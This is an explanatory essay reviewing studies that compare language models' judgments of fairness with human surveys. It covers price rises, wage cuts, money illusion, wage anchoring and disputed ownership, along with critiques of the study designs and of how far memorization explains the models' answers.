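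For the $20 price, Horton and colleagues point out that the left-leaning personas, which always objected, agree with most of the Canadians. They guess that the 1986 sample may have leaned left, since it came from Toronto and Vancouver, and they call this view speculative. The survey result can't confirm it. Suppose a share *L* of the sample leaned left and always objected, while everyone else objected at a rate *r*. Then

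*L* + (1 − *L*) × *r* = 0.82.

An overall objection rate of 82 percent could arise if 82 percent of the sample leaned left and all of them objected, but nobody else did. It could also arise if 64 percent leaned left and all of them objected, along with half of the others. If left-leaning people and everyone else objected at the same rate of 82 percent, objections would be unrelated to political leaning.

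The lettuce story gives more reason to doubt the guess. In the same surveys, 79 percent of respondents accepted a price increase that covered the grocer's higher cost. If the sample did lean left, many left-leaning Canadians must have found one increase unfair and the other acceptable. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 would make that distinction when answering as a socialist, because the store's costs never rise.

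This is the main limit of the design, and some algebra makes it precise. As before, let the price go from *p*₀ to *p*₁ and the store's cost from *c*₀ to *c*₁. Suppose that a fairness score falls by *a* for each dollar the customer loses and by *b* for each dollar the store gains. Then

score = constant − *a*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) − *b*[(*p*₁ − *p*₀) − (*c*₁ − *c*₀)].

The shovel story mentions no change in cost. If there is none, the customer's loss equals the store's gain at every price, and the formula shrinks to

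score = constant − (*a* + *b*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

The 0.006 points per dollar in GPT-4's answers is an estimate of *a* + *b*. It could all be *a*, a dislike of paying more whatever the reason, or all be *b*, an objection to the store gaining at the customer's expense, which is what dual entitlement describes. More runs or more prices would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate *a* from *b*. To separate them, a researcher has to change the store's cost as well. When the cost rises by as much as the price, the store gains nothing and the term with *b* disappears.

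The slope is also a poor guide to how much the reason for a price rise would matter. Taken literally, it means that removing the store's $5 gain could raise the score by at most 0.03 points on the four-point scale. Among the Canadians, the share who objected was 61 percentage points lower for the lettuce than for the shovels, and the difference in hardship is unlikely to explain the whole gap. People seem to treat covering a cost and exploiting a shortage as different kinds of act, and a formula based on dollar amounts doesn't capture that distinction. A language model's answers might show the same pattern.

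GPT-4 may also infer a reason for the price increase that the story leaves out, much as models seem to have inferred a typical wage in the dishwashing experiment. A store that charges an extra dollar after a storm could be covering a more expensive delivery, but an extra $85 is hard to explain that way. A model that objected only to unjustified gains could therefore still judge larger increases more harshly, because it would take them as stronger evidence of profiteering. Stating the store's costs in the prompt would prevent this inference.

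Horton's 2023 paper proposed trying different "justifications for the price increase" and called such extensions trivially easy. The main design of the 2026 revision doesn't include them. Its reworded versions change the product and the occasion, but its examples, such as a bakery before a holiday and sunscreen before a heat wave, still involve a seller charging more when demand is high.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported how a language model judges a firm that raises prices because its costs rose, a firm that keeps a cost saving, or a shop that auctions scarce goods.

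A small experiment is still needed that keeps the snowstorm and the four prices but varies the wholesale cost. In one version the cost would be unchanged, and in the other it would have risen by as much as the price. With the same six personas and 100 runs, that makes 4,800 answers, and a condition with no persona would add 800. Hardship might explain a difference between the shovel and lettuce questions, but it couldn't explain one between these two versions, because both include the storm. If the model judges the increase less harshly when the cost has risen, it is responding to the reason for the increase. If it doesn't, it is reacting to the higher price. A new sample of people would also need to judge both versions, since the 1986 surveys have no figure for a shovel whose wholesale cost went up.

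The story about a retained saving would add a different check, because the table maker's cost falls by $20 but the price stays at $200. A model that judges only price increases unfair would have no reason to call this unfair. One that follows a strict cost-plus rule should call it unfair every time, whereas the Canadians were split.

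## Pay cuts, raises and inflation

An employer can reduce what a worker's pay will buy by cutting the wage, or by raising it less than prices go up. If the wage grows by a fraction *g* while prices grow by a fraction *π*, the change in what the pay will buy, called the real change, is

real change = (1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *π*) − 1.

In the 1986 surveys, people objected to a pay cut almost three times as often as to a below-inflation raise that reduced purchasing power by nearly the same amount. Someone who judged only by purchasing power would treat the two alike. Wages are therefore a better test of entitlement than GPT-4's shovel prices, where every extra dollar was both a loss to the customer and a gain to the store.

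People also act on this difference between pay cuts and inflation. Economist Writing Every Day's *Free download* (2022) summarizes a laboratory experiment with a simulated recession, which its author ran with Dan Houser. Some participants playing employers cut their employee's wage, and the employees retaliated by shirking, so the employers would probably have done better to leave wages alone. Employees reacted less strongly when inflation lowered their real wage without a cut in dollars.

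Shafir, Diamond and Tversky (1997), in *Money Illusion*, proposed that people often think about a transaction in dollars and in real terms at once, and that this pulls their judgment toward the dollar figure. Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025), in *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, gave twelve scenarios from their survey to GPT-5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered each scenario ten times, each time in a new chat, giving 60 answers per scenario.

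### Two stories about raises

In one story, Ann and Barbara graduate from the same college a year apart and take similar jobs at $30,000 a year. After a year with no inflation, Ann gets a 2 percent raise, or $600. After a year with 4 percent inflation, Barbara gets a 5 percent raise, or $1,500. Ann's pay now buys 2 percent more, and Barbara's buys just under 1 percent more. In the survey, separate groups each answered one of three questions about them: who was doing better in economic terms, who was happier, and who was more likely to leave if each received an offer from another firm.

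The other story concerns two small publishing firms, Ablex and Booklink, with a dozen editors each. In a year with no inflation, Ablex gives half its editors a 6 percent raise and the other half 1 percent. The following year inflation is 9 percent, and Booklink gives half its editors 15 percent and the other half 10 percent. One question is which firm was likely to have more morale problems. In another, an editor with the lower raise at each firm gets an outside offer, and respondents judge which of the two was more likely to leave.

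*Are Chinese Individuals prone to Money Illusion?* (Mees and Franses, 2011) reports that the American respondents were travelers at Newark airport, shoppers at two New Jersey malls and Princeton students. Mees and Franses gave a Chinese version of the survey to more than 400 students and technology workers in Beijing. Their results show how much two groups of people can differ on the same questions. The table gives the answers in percent and the total variation distances calculated from them.

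| Question | Possible answers | Models | Americans | Distance, models to Americans | Distance, Beijing to Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was doing better in economic terms? | Ann / Barbara | 98 / 2 | 71 / 29 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Who was happier? | Ann / Barbara | 47 / 53 | 36 / 64 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Who was more likely to leave? | Ann / Barbara | 18 / 82 | 65 / 35 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Which firm had more morale problems? | Ablex / Booklink / same | 60 / 7 / 33 | 49 / 8 / 43 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
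| Which editor was more likely to leave? | Ablex / Booklink / equally likely | 58 / 17 / 25 | 57 / 5 / 38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The models differed most from people on whether Ann or Barbara would leave. Most Americans chose Ann, who had the smaller raise in dollars, and the Beijing respondents split in exactly the same proportions. Most of the models' answers named Barbara, whose raise was worth less after inflation.

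The models' answers to the two questions were also less consistent than people's. Most Americans thought that Barbara was happier and that Ann was more likely to leave, which makes sense. Among the models' answers, 53 percent named Barbara as happier and 82 percent named her as more likely to leave. Because those shares add up to more than 100 percent, at least one model must have usually named Barbara on both questions, or named her almost every time on one and often on the other.

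The wording of the question affected the models' answers more than people's. Cramér's V measures this effect on a scale from 0 (the wording makes no difference) to 1. For the three questions about Ann and Barbara, it was 0.26 in the original survey and 0.28 in Ziano and colleagues' 2021 replication, according to FORRT's *Money Illusion*, an entry in an online record of replications. The figures that Ciganovic and colleagues report for the six models give a value of 0.67.

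The researchers suggest that models usually reason in real terms when a question calls for an objective evaluation, and answer more like people when it calls for a subjective one. The economic question fits this, and so does one about three people who each sell a house after a year. Adam got the best deal in real terms, because he sold at a 23 percent loss while prices in general fell by 25 percent. The models ranked his deal first 98 percent of the time, and people did so 37 percent of the time. Two other results fit poorly. The researchers' conclusion lists the question about Ann or Barbara leaving among those with human-like answers, although most of the models' answers were the opposite of most people's. And in a question about booksellers, the models made the usual human mistake. Tom's shop had paid $20 for a book, and Joe's shop had paid $22 for the same book a year later, after 10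 percent inflation. Tom then sold his copy for $44, and Joe sold his for $45. The two copies cost the same after adjusting for inflation, so Joe did better, but 77 percent of the models' answers and 87 percent of people's named Tom.

The morale question produced one of the closest matches, and the models' answers were closer to the Americans' than the Beijing respondents' were. Mees and Franses could not explain why 27 percent of their respondents expected more trouble at Booklink. A model that calculated exactly could choose Ablex without any money illusion, because the gap between editors was slightly larger there. If all the editors started on the same salary, the better-treated ones ended up 5.0 percent ahead of their colleagues at Ablex and 4.5 percent ahead at Booklink. The usual reading treats the real raises as the same in both firms, so it assumes that anyone who picks Ablex has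 been misled by the dollar figures, since 6 percent is six times 1 percent and 15 percent is only one and a half times 10 percent.

### How much the comparison can bear

Neither story contains a pay cut, and nobody's pay buys less than it did before. Even the Booklink editor who does worst gains almost 1 percent in real terms. Dual entitlement is about losses from a baseline, so a model could match people on all five questions without responding to that kind of loss. The editors' case comes closest to raising a question of fairness, but their complaint would be that a colleague got more.

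The models also had to predict how workers would react, whereas respondents to the 1986 surveys judged whether employers had acted fairly. A model could call Ablex's raises fair and still predict that its editors would complain. It could base that prediction on training text about money illusion, and some of the answers did identify the scenario as a case of money illusion or cite the 1997 study. But repetition of the published result can't explain the answers about who would leave, because models repeating it would have chosen Ann.

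Ciganovic and colleagues call their study exploratory and publish only the pooled answers of the six models. The near-even split on happiness could mean that every model sometimes chose Ann and sometimes Barbara, or that three models nearly always chose Ann and three nearly always chose Barbara. The variance they report, 0.25, doesn't distinguish these cases, because for a two-way question it depends only on the pooled percentages (0.47 × 0.53). Their significance tests treat all 60 answers as independent, even though they come from ten runs of each model.

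The human figures are uncertain too. Only 69 Americans answered the happiness question, so the margin of error is about 11 points and a distance of 0.11 is no evidence of a difference. For the editors' story, the appendix in Mees and Franses gives the American sample as 362 in one place and 72 in another. On the question of who would leave, which 139 Americans answered, the gap of 47 points is too large to be explained by sampling error in the human data.

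The researchers used the free chatbot websites at their default settings, so they did not control the temperature or any hidden instructions. They added "answer the question in the requested format" to every prompt because the models often avoided a direct answer in early trials. The percentages therefore describe the answers the models gave when pressed to choose.

### A number that pulls and a wage that is owed

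A wage mentioned in a prompt can change a model's answer even if nobody is entitled to that wage. An early example is *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor* (Soatto, 2022), a study done for a school science competition. Soatto showed people on the survey platform Prolific a job description for a materials worker and asked what hourly wage would be fair. Some groups were also told the minimum wage. Soatto gave GPT-3 the same questions and used the probabilities it assigned to possible answers as its distribution of responses.

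| Minimum wage in the question | Average fair wage, people | Average fair wage, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | $19.55 | $14.52 |
| "There is no minimum wage" | $19.59 | $8.38 |
| $5 | $15.24 | $8.59 |
| $10 | $17.39 | $10.69 |
| $15 | $19.01 | $14.80 |
| $20 | $24.86 | $18.16 |

Psychologists call this anchoring, the influence of a number, even an irrelevant one, on a later estimate. In a classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, and the result affected their estimates of how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. When Soatto asked GPT-3 a similar question, its most probable answer was 9 percent when the prompt mentioned 10 percent, and 54 percent when it mentioned 65 percent.

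The low minimum wages give the best evidence of anchoring. A minimum of $20 might raise the answers because paying less would be illegal, but a legal floor of $5 is no reason to think that a materials worker deserves less, although a reader could infer from it that the job is in a poor area. Telling GPT-3 that there was no minimum wage also changed its answers, while the same information hardly affected people. One of GPT-3's answers was that a fair wage would then be $0. When the minimum was an absurd $100, 62 percent of people gave figures close to it, but only about 1 percent of GPT-3's distribution was near that amount.

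GPT-3 is several generations old, and some of Soatto's figures for it should be treated with caution. Soatto reports that its answers varied far less than people's, with a standard deviation of $0.36 when the question mentioned no minimum. That is inconsistent with the $0.48 gap between the mean and median of those answers, because a mean can never be more than one standard deviation from the median. Another check in the study gives a standard deviation of $1.47, which is still well below the $5.39 for people. Answers from the online interface were also unstable. With the temperature at 0, GPT-3 named $15 as a fair wage for a worker referred to as "he", and 25 minutes later it named $12.

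The photocopying story separates the effect of an anchor from that of an entitlement. An anchor affects anyone who reads the number, while an entitlement depends on a particular person's history. Both versions of the story mention the old wage of $9 and the market wage of $7, but people judged the case of the current employee very differently from that of the replacement. If the numbers had merely pulled respondents' sense of the right wage up or down, they would have done so equally in both cases.

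Real workers' reactions to their current wage are harder to interpret. *Salary Matching and Pay Cut Reduction for Job Seekers with Loss Aversion* (2025) finds behavior consistent with job seekers using their current salary as a reference point, and offers several possible reasons. They may think lower pay is unfair, but they may also reject all pay cuts as a rule of thumb, use their salary as a benchmark in negotiations, or have debts that a smaller paycheck wouldn't cover. Neither a person judging a story about a photocopying shop nor a language model has such debts at stake, so third-party verdicts are a better test of entitlement than job choices.

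### Wage cuts that models have yet to judge

No study appears to have tested a language model on either the photocopying pair or the pair that compares a pay cut with a raise below inflation. The fairness experiment by Horton and colleagues uses the shovel story, which involves no workers. Testing a model on both pairs would show whether its answers take account of a worker's claim, and whether they treat that claim as an amount of dollars or of purchasing power.

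| What the model goes by | Current employee cut to $7, or replacement hired at $7 | 7% cut without inflation, or 5% raise with 12% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| The worker is entitled to the same dollars | Cutting the employee's pay is worse | The cut is worse |
| The worker is entitled to the same purchasing power | Cutting the employee's pay is worse | About equally bad |
| Only the level of pay matters, whoever receives it | Equally bad | About equally bad |
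| Canadians who said "unfair" in 1986 | 83% and 27% | 62% and 22% |

A model that judges pay by its purchasing power would answer the inflation pair differently from the Canadians, but could still respect entitlements. This is a real possibility, because most of the answers about Ann and Barbara were that the worker with the smaller real raise would leave. The answers about the editors suggest the opposite, if anything, so the published results don't support a confident prediction.

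The firm's side of dual entitlement is also untested for wages. Neither 1997 story mentions whether the employer is making money, but the Canadians were far more willing to accept a pay cut from a company that was losing money. Another 1986 story would be harder for a model that had learned only to look for a drop in someone's pay. A business in a town with high unemployment asks four equally qualified applicants for the lowest salary they would accept, and hires the one who names the smallest figure. None of the applicants has a wage there to lose, yet 64 percent of 154 respondents called the hiring unfair. Kahneman and colleagues presumed that people objected because the competition between applicants benefits the firm.

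## Who owns a disputed object

In the stories about prices and pay, a claim rests on the terms people are used to. When two people quarrel over an object, each can usually base a claim on the object's past instead. For example, one may have found it first, while the other repaired it. *Ownership*, an encyclopedia entry (Friedman, 2025), describes ownership as a relationship that typically gives someone rights over a thing that other people don't share. Owners may use the thing, decide who else may use it, and sell it or give it away. Judging who owns something therefore means judging who is entitled to it.

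### Grounds for a claim

The simplest ground for ownership is having had the object first. In *First Possession Beyond the Law*, Friedman and Neary propose that people assume the first person known to possess an object owns it, and they find signs of this in young children as well as adults.

Labor can override that assumption. In *The Effect of Creative Labor on Property-Ownership Transfer* (Kanngiesser, Gjersoe and Hood, 2010), participants and an experimenter borrowed modeling clay from each other and molded it into new objects. Participants were more likely to say that the clay now belonged to the borrower after this creative work than after the borrower had merely held it. The value of the materials seems to matter too. In *Not by labor alone* (Kanngiesser and Hood, 2014), participants read about artists who used someone else's materials. They said the artist owned the artwork more often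 when the materials were cheap, and also when the artist's work had made the materials more valuable.

People are more likely to accept an ownership claim when others witnessed the event it is based on. Casiraghi, Faigenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Social Validation Influences Individuals' Judgments about Ownership*, gave 359 adults stories such as one in which X discovers some material and Z, unaware of this, makes something out of it. Only 2 percent sided with the discoverer when nobody had witnessed the discovery, but 25 percent did when many people had. Whether X had told people about the discovery made no significant difference.

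The previous owner's intentions also affect who people think owns an object. Blazsek and Heintz (2025), in *Is Mind-Reading Involved in Ownership Judgments?*, wrote pairs of stories that differ only in a small cue to those intentions. In one pair, a man on a train takes a newspaper that another passenger was reading. In one version the passenger has got off and left it on the seat, and in the other he has got up for a while and left all his belongings there. Across this and two similar pairs, 70 percent of respondents named the taker as the new owner when the item seemed free to take, compared with 38 percent when it didn't.

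That 38 percent is surprisingly high for items that somebody apparently meant to keep. It may reflect a deeper disagreement about ownership. *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases* (Zhang, Bloom and Jara-Ettinger, 2024) reports experiments in which 120 American adults judged simple events where an object might change hands. Participants agreed about some events and disagreed sharply about others. Individual answers suggested at least two intuitive theories of ownership, one based on what people intend and the other on who physically has the object. A second group of 120 overestimated how many people would agree with them. In further experiments, a person's view of who owned the object predicted what they thought each party could acceptably do with it, so the disagreement is probably not just about the word "own".

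### Lawsuits as survey questions

These grounds conflict in some property lawsuits. DeScioli and Karpoff (2015), in *People's Judgments About Classic Property Law Cases*, condensed ten lawsuits over found objects into short stories and gave each to between 56 and 60 people online, asking for their personal opinion rather than a legal one. In the oldest case, *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a young man finds a ring and takes it to a goldsmith, who keeps the jewel. Every respondent said the jewel belonged to the finder. But when the researchers added that the ring's original owner had turned up, 84 percent said it belonged to the owner. The court likewise described the finder's claim as stronger than the goldsmith's but weaker than the original owner's.

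In most of the other cases, the finder's opponent is the person who owns the place where the object turned up.

| Case | What happened | Court favored | People who favored the finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridges v. Hawkesworth* (1851) | Customer finds cash on a shop floor | Finder | 75% |
| *McAvoy v. Medina* (1866) | Customer finds a wallet on a table in a barbershop | Barber | 56% |
| *South Staffordshire Water Co. v. Sharman* (1896) | Hired cleaner finds gold rings at the bottom of a pool | Landowner | 8% |
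| *Danielson v. Roberts* (1904) | Two boys hired to clean a henhouse find gold coins | Finders | 9% |
| *Hannah v. Peel* (1945) | Soldier stationed in a house finds jewelry there | Finder | 2% |

No simple rule like "finders, keepers" fits these answers, and in the last two cases nearly everyone disagreed with the court. The cases differ in many ways, so they can't show which detail matters. *Ownership Dilemmas* (DeScioli, Karpoff and De Freitas, 2017), a controlled follow-up, confirmed one likely reason for the differing answers, which is that people side with a finder more often in a public space than in a private one.

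### Forty-two disputes for people and models

Xiao and colleagues wrote 42 stories in which two to four parties have a claim to the same thing. The stories cover how someone first acquires an object, whether a sale or gift transfers it, and how years of possession or care affect ownership. They also cover things made from another person's materials and the property of groups that split up. In one story, a walnut from a tree on A's land falls from an overhanging branch onto B's land. In another, a dragon-boat team splits in two and both halves want the flag.

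The 108 participants, all in China, judged every story in a single survey of about 20 minutes, using sliders to divide 100 points among the claimants. The 24 model configurations ranged from GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, to recent systems such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The models received the same stories in Chinese and divided the points five times for each story, without giving reasons. Both people and models were told that the questions did not call for a legal answer. A division of 70 to 30 means that one claim is stronger than the other, not that the first claimant has a 70 percent chance of being the sole owner.

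Xiao and colleagues measured how similar two respondents were by subtracting the average total variation distance between their answers from 1. The average similarity was 0.700 for two people, 0.698 for a person and a model, and 0.829 for two models. On average, two people disagreed about where to put about 30 of the 100 points, as did a person and a model, while two models disagreed about 17.

By this measure, a model resembles a person about as closely as another person does. This result is weaker than it sounds, because very different models can get the same score. Suppose half of the population gives all 100 points to A and the other half gives them all to B. Two people picked at random then differ by 50 points on average. A model that always divides the points equally matches nobody and differs from everyone by 50 points. A model that always gives everything to A matches half of the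 people and differs from the other half by 100 points, which also averages 50. All three comparisons therefore give a similarity of 0.50.

Every story also has an answer that is at least as close to people's answers, on average, as those answers are to one another. When a story has two claimants, the median human answer is one such answer. A model at the center of human opinion would therefore normally score above 0.700. The models' answers cluster together, but not quite where people's do. Xiao and colleagues found that the human and model averages differed on several of the main dimensions of disagreement.

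Those dimensions come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the patterns along which answers vary most. The first 18 account for 80 percent of the variation among people. The models varied less than people on all 18, and their total variance was 32.6 percent of the human figure. Models also show less variety on other tasks. For example, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that models' answers to legal questions about what is reasonable were broadly in line with people's but varied far less.

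Within a single answer, by contrast, the models spread their points more widely than people did. Xiao and colleagues measured this with normalized entropy. If claimant *i* receives a share *p*ᵢ of the points and there are *k* claimants, then

evenness = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ ÷ log *k*,

which is 0 when one claimant gets everything and 1 when all get the same. The average was 0.788 for models and 0.506 for people. In a dispute between two parties, an evenness of 0.788 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, and 0.506 to one of about 89 to 11. A model that gives each side something may look as though it has taken account of both views. If all the models do this, though, nobody is left to speak for the people who think that one party owns the object outright.

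Xiao and colleagues also used a measure called energy distance to compare the full spread of each model's answers with people's. It doubles the average distance between the model's answers and people's, then subtracts the average distance among the model's own answers and the average distance among people's. A lower score means the model is closer to people, although five runs are too few for a precise figure. Qwen 3.8 Max was closest, averaging 0.187, and Gemma 3 12B was furthest away, at 0.522. Newer models were not reliably closer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.374, while the older GPT-5 scored 0.324. Averaged over the models, the distance was 0.233 for stories about materials and contributions, but 0.509 for stories about sales and gifts that had gone wrong.

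### Joining a camp or landing between camps

For each story, Xiao and colleagues checked separately for people and models whether the answers gathered around one shared judgment, formed rival camps or were scattered. The models shared a judgment in 28 stories and people in 18. The models formed rival camps in 5 stories and people in 14. Answers were scattered in 9 stories for the models and 10 for people.

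People formed camps in 14 of the 42 stories and models did in 5, but never in the same story. In the 14 stories where people had camps, the models shared a single judgment in 11 and were scattered in 3. The lack of overlap could be due to chance, since 5 stories picked at random from the 42 would miss all 14 about 12 percent of the time. Model camps were also harder to establish because they had to pass extra checks, such as including several configurations. The safer conclusion is that disagreement among models does not indicate where people disagree.

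The table gives seven of the stories that Xiao and colleagues chose as illustrations. Each number is the most central answer in its group.

| Disputed object | Points for | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit woven from another person's grass | The maker | Agree on 90 | Agree on 80 |
| Sword forged from another person's iron | The maker | Camps at 14 and 70 | Agree on 70 |
| Tent shared by two partners | The partner who bought it | Camps at 51 and 100 | Agree on 70 |
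| Phone number reassigned by mistake | The first user | Camps at 0, 50 and 100 | Agree on 25 |
| Amber lost to a wave | The later finder | Agree on 100 | Camps at 40 and 70 |
| Piano donated for a music class that is then canceled | The donor | Agree on 85 | Camps at 15 and 60 |
| Cottage occupied for many years | The earlier owner | Agree on 89 | Agree on 45 |

People disagreed about who owns the iron sword, and the models' shared judgment matched only the larger group's view. That group and the models both gave the smith 70 points. The smaller group gave the smith only 14, because they thought whoever supplied the iron had by far the better claim.

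The models missed a split in people's judgments about the tent. Some people thought the partners owned it almost equally, and others thought it belonged entirely to the partner who had bought it. The models gave the buyer 70 points, which matches neither view but is close to the midpoint between them, so a researcher who looked only at averages could mistake it for a good match.

In the amber story, A digs a piece of amber out of the sand on a public beach, but a wave washes it away before A can pick it up. B, who knows nothing of this, finds it nearby and takes it. People typically said the amber was entirely B's. One group of models gave B 70 points, while another gave B only 40 and so favored A. Both groups gave A a substantial share for discovering the amber, even though A never possessed it.

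People sometimes accept a claim of this kind. DeScioli and Karpoff describe two earlier findings with opposite results. In one, based on the lawsuit *Pierson v. Post*, a man named Post is hunting a fox when Pierson kills it, and most people gave the fox to Pierson. In the other, someone throws a rock to dislodge a gem from a cliff and another person picks the gem up, and 90 percent sided with the person who threw the rock. The models that favored A may have judged the amber more as people judge the gem. Their answers fit a recognizable reason for ownership, but people didn't think it applied to the amber.

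### When the story changes

Xiao and colleagues also compared related stories to see whether the models' answers shifted as people's did. As the material went from grass to iron to gold, both people and models gave the maker a smaller share. Between the grass rabbit and a gold necklace, the maker's average share fell by 43 points among people and by 21 among models. This 22-point difference (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 29) is unlikely to be due to chance.

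A model that always sided with the maker, or always split the points equally, would show no fall at all. The models' answers therefore do respond to something about the competing claims, and in the same direction as people's. But the smaller fall could have two causes. The models may give less weight to the supplier's gold, or they may weigh it as people do and then give a more cautious answer. Suppose a model takes the human average *h* and moves it part of the way toward an equal split:

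model's answer = 50 + *k*(*h* − 50), with *k* between 0 and 1.

Every change in the human average is then multiplied by *k*. The central answers for the grass rabbit, 90 and 80, give a *k* of 0.75, which would reduce a fall of 43 points to 32. On this rough estimate, about half of the gap between people and models comes from caution, and the rest from a real difference in how they weigh the claims.

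The procedure may also have widened the gap. The participants judged all 42 stories in one survey and could compare the grass with the gold, whereas the models saw each story in a fresh conversation. Kahneman and colleagues found that comparison can lead people to apply principles they otherwise wouldn't, so it may explain part of the 43-point fall among the participants.

It is also unclear which difference between the stories people and models were responding to, because the object and the work that goes into it change along with the material, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Li and Dong (2023), in *How you get it matters*, separated some of the possible influences in experiments with Chinese students. Their stories used both cheap materials (plastic, wood and clay) and expensive ones (gold, rosewood and diamond). The finished object still changed with the material, but for each material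 they separately varied how the maker had obtained it and how much value the work had added. Expensive material did not weaken the maker's claim. When 96 students judged only stories in which the maker "takes" the material, its original value made no significant difference. In the two larger experiments, students were if anything slightly more willing to side with the maker when the material was expensive.

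How the maker got the material mattered much more. The students favored the original owner when the maker had taken, stolen or borrowed it, but were about evenly split when the maker had found it. They were also more willing to side with the maker when the work had added a great deal of value, unless the material was stolen. These results conflict with Kanngiesser and Hood's finding that people side with the artist less often when the materials are expensive. The fall from grass to gold may therefore reflect how much of the object's value the maker created, rather than the price of the material. A weaver who turns wild grass into an intricate rabbit creates nearly all of its value, while much of a gold necklace's value was already in the gold.

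The models matched people better in some comparisons with dogs. When a couple separated, both people and models gave more to a partner who had cared for the other's dog than to one who had shared the use of an ordinary possession, and by a similar amount. When someone found a lost dog or object and the original owner reappeared years later, people still distinguished sharply between caring for the dog and keeping the object, but the models did so much less. People gave the caregiver of a plant a share 11 points higher than the caregiver of a companion robot, whereas models gave the plant's caregiver a share 4 points lower.

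Public recognition is another factor on which models and people differ in direction. In stories that state that other people have come to regard the later holder as the owner, the later holder's share was 16 points higher among models and about 4 points lower among people than in stories that don't. Caution can't explain this, because moving every answer toward an equal split shrinks a change but never reverses it. This is the study's strongest evidence that the models rank some claims differently from people, although the two sets of stories also differ in other ways.

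Despite this result, recognition can affect how people judge ownership. In the stories by Casiraghi and colleagues, witnesses strengthened the claim of the person who came first. People may think that recognition can protect an existing claim but can't create one for somebody who arrives later.

People and models can disagree widely, as in the cottage story. A inherits a remote cottage and keeps the documents. B, believing it abandoned, moves in and maintains it for many years, and the neighbors come to see B as the owner. People gave A 89 points, while the models gave B slightly more than half. The models may favor B because they learned from legal writing. Many legal systems let someone who occupies land openly for long enough become its owner, a rule called adverse possession. Telling a model that a question doesn't call for a legal answer may not remove the influence of such rules. A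 researcher could test this with cases in which the law and public opinion disagree. For example, a model that follows the court in *Hannah v. Peel* would give the jewelry to the soldier, while 98 percent of the people surveyed gave it to the owner of the house.

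## Recall of famous studies or a general pattern of judgment

A language model could have learned to call the $20 shovel unfair in several ways. It may have memorized the story and the finding that 82 percent of respondents objected. It may have learned the textbook lesson that people dislike price gouging, meaning steep price rises on goods that buyers urgently need. Or it may have learned a general habit of judging by baselines from ordinary complaints about shops, landlords and employers, and only this habit resembles dual entitlement.

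All of these lead to the same verdict on the shovel, but they give different predictions for other cases.

| What the model has learned | New product: sunscreen before a heat wave | Reversed case: an emergency price rise that only covers a higher cost | Unpublished survey with new stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shovel story and its percentages | No guidance, unless the model treats it as the shovel story in disguise | No guidance, or the shovel verdict copied by mistake | No guidance |
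| The lesson about price gouging | Unfair | Unfair | Accurate on gouging, unreliable elsewhere |
| A habit of judging by baselines | Unfair | Acceptable | Accurate wherever people judge by the baseline |

A model may well have learned all of them. A test can only show which one its answers depend on in the cases tested.

### Thirty new versions of the shovel story

Horton and colleagues worried that GPT-4 had memorized both the 1986 study and other texts linking political labels to views on markets, so they repeated their grid of six personas and four prices with three sets of altered prompts. First, they translated the story into ten languages, including French, Arabic, Greek and Japanese. Second, they had GPT-4 write ten variations that changed the product, place or event, such as one about a bookstore that charges more for novels after the author announces a signing. Third, they asked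 GPT-4 for ten "adversarial" stories, as diverse as possible, that would get people to answer differently. GPT-4 judged every version ten times for each persona and price, which gave about 2,400 answers per set.

| Version | Drop in rating per extra dollar | Gap between libertarian and socialist personas | Variation explained by politics and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | 0.006 | 2.30 | 85% |
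| Ten languages | 0.004 | 1.45 | 46% |
| Ten reworded stories | 0.009 | 2.23 | 83% |
| Ten "adversarial" stories | 0.007 | 2.38 | 82% |

The political pattern barely changed in the reworded and adversarial sets. The leftist persona was slightly stricter than the socialist one in the reworded set, but no left-leaning persona was more tolerant than a right-leaning one. Higher prices also lowered the ratings in every set. Raising the price from $20 to $100 reduced them by 0.32 to 0.72 points on the four-point scale, depending on the set.

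Translation had a larger effect. The liberal persona became slightly more tolerant than the moderate one, and the conservative persona became almost indistinguishable from the moderate one. With the effect of price removed, the moderate persona's rating fell from 2.86 to 2.35, about as much as an $80 price increase lowered ratings in the original English version. Horton and colleagues suggest that "liberal" and "conservative" mean different things in other languages. In French, for example, *libéral* often describes someone who favors free markets. If they are right, GPT-4's answers changed with the meaning of the label even when the story stayed the same.

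These tests are evidence against the narrowest kind of memorization, because GPT-4 had no published percentages for sunscreen or novels to repeat. They do much less to show whether it has only learned that price gouging is unfair or has a general habit of judging fairness against a baseline. The result that held up best is the political ordering, which a model can produce for bread as well as for shovels by using stereotypes about socialists and libertarians.

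GPT-4 also wrote the stories it was tested on. It could change only the features it treated as variable, and its adversarial stories kept the format of the others, in which a seller charges more after some event. A person who knew the 1986 surveys and wanted to reverse the answers would have changed the seller's costs, as the lettuce story does. Horton and colleagues did not put the new stories to people, so there is no evidence that the adversarial ones would have changed people's answers.

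They also argue more broadly that memorization isn't always a fault. They compare two students of game theory, one who has memorized the solution to the prisoner's dilemma and is lost when the payoffs change, and another who has memorized the definition of an equilibrium and can apply it to any game. They think language models are often more like the second student. The comparison is fair, but showing that a model is like the second student requires testing it on problems where the memorized answer would be wrong, and none of the shovel variations is known to be such a problem.

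### Results that models know but do not repeat

Horton and colleagues also used dictator games, in which one player alone decides how to divide money. They took the games from a 2002 paper by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin that is almost certainly in the models' training text. In one game, 52 percent of the human players chose 400 for each player over a division with a larger total. Without personas, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the larger total, and Llama 3 70B was more selfish. Each model was consistent over 100 runs, and none resembled the mixed human population.

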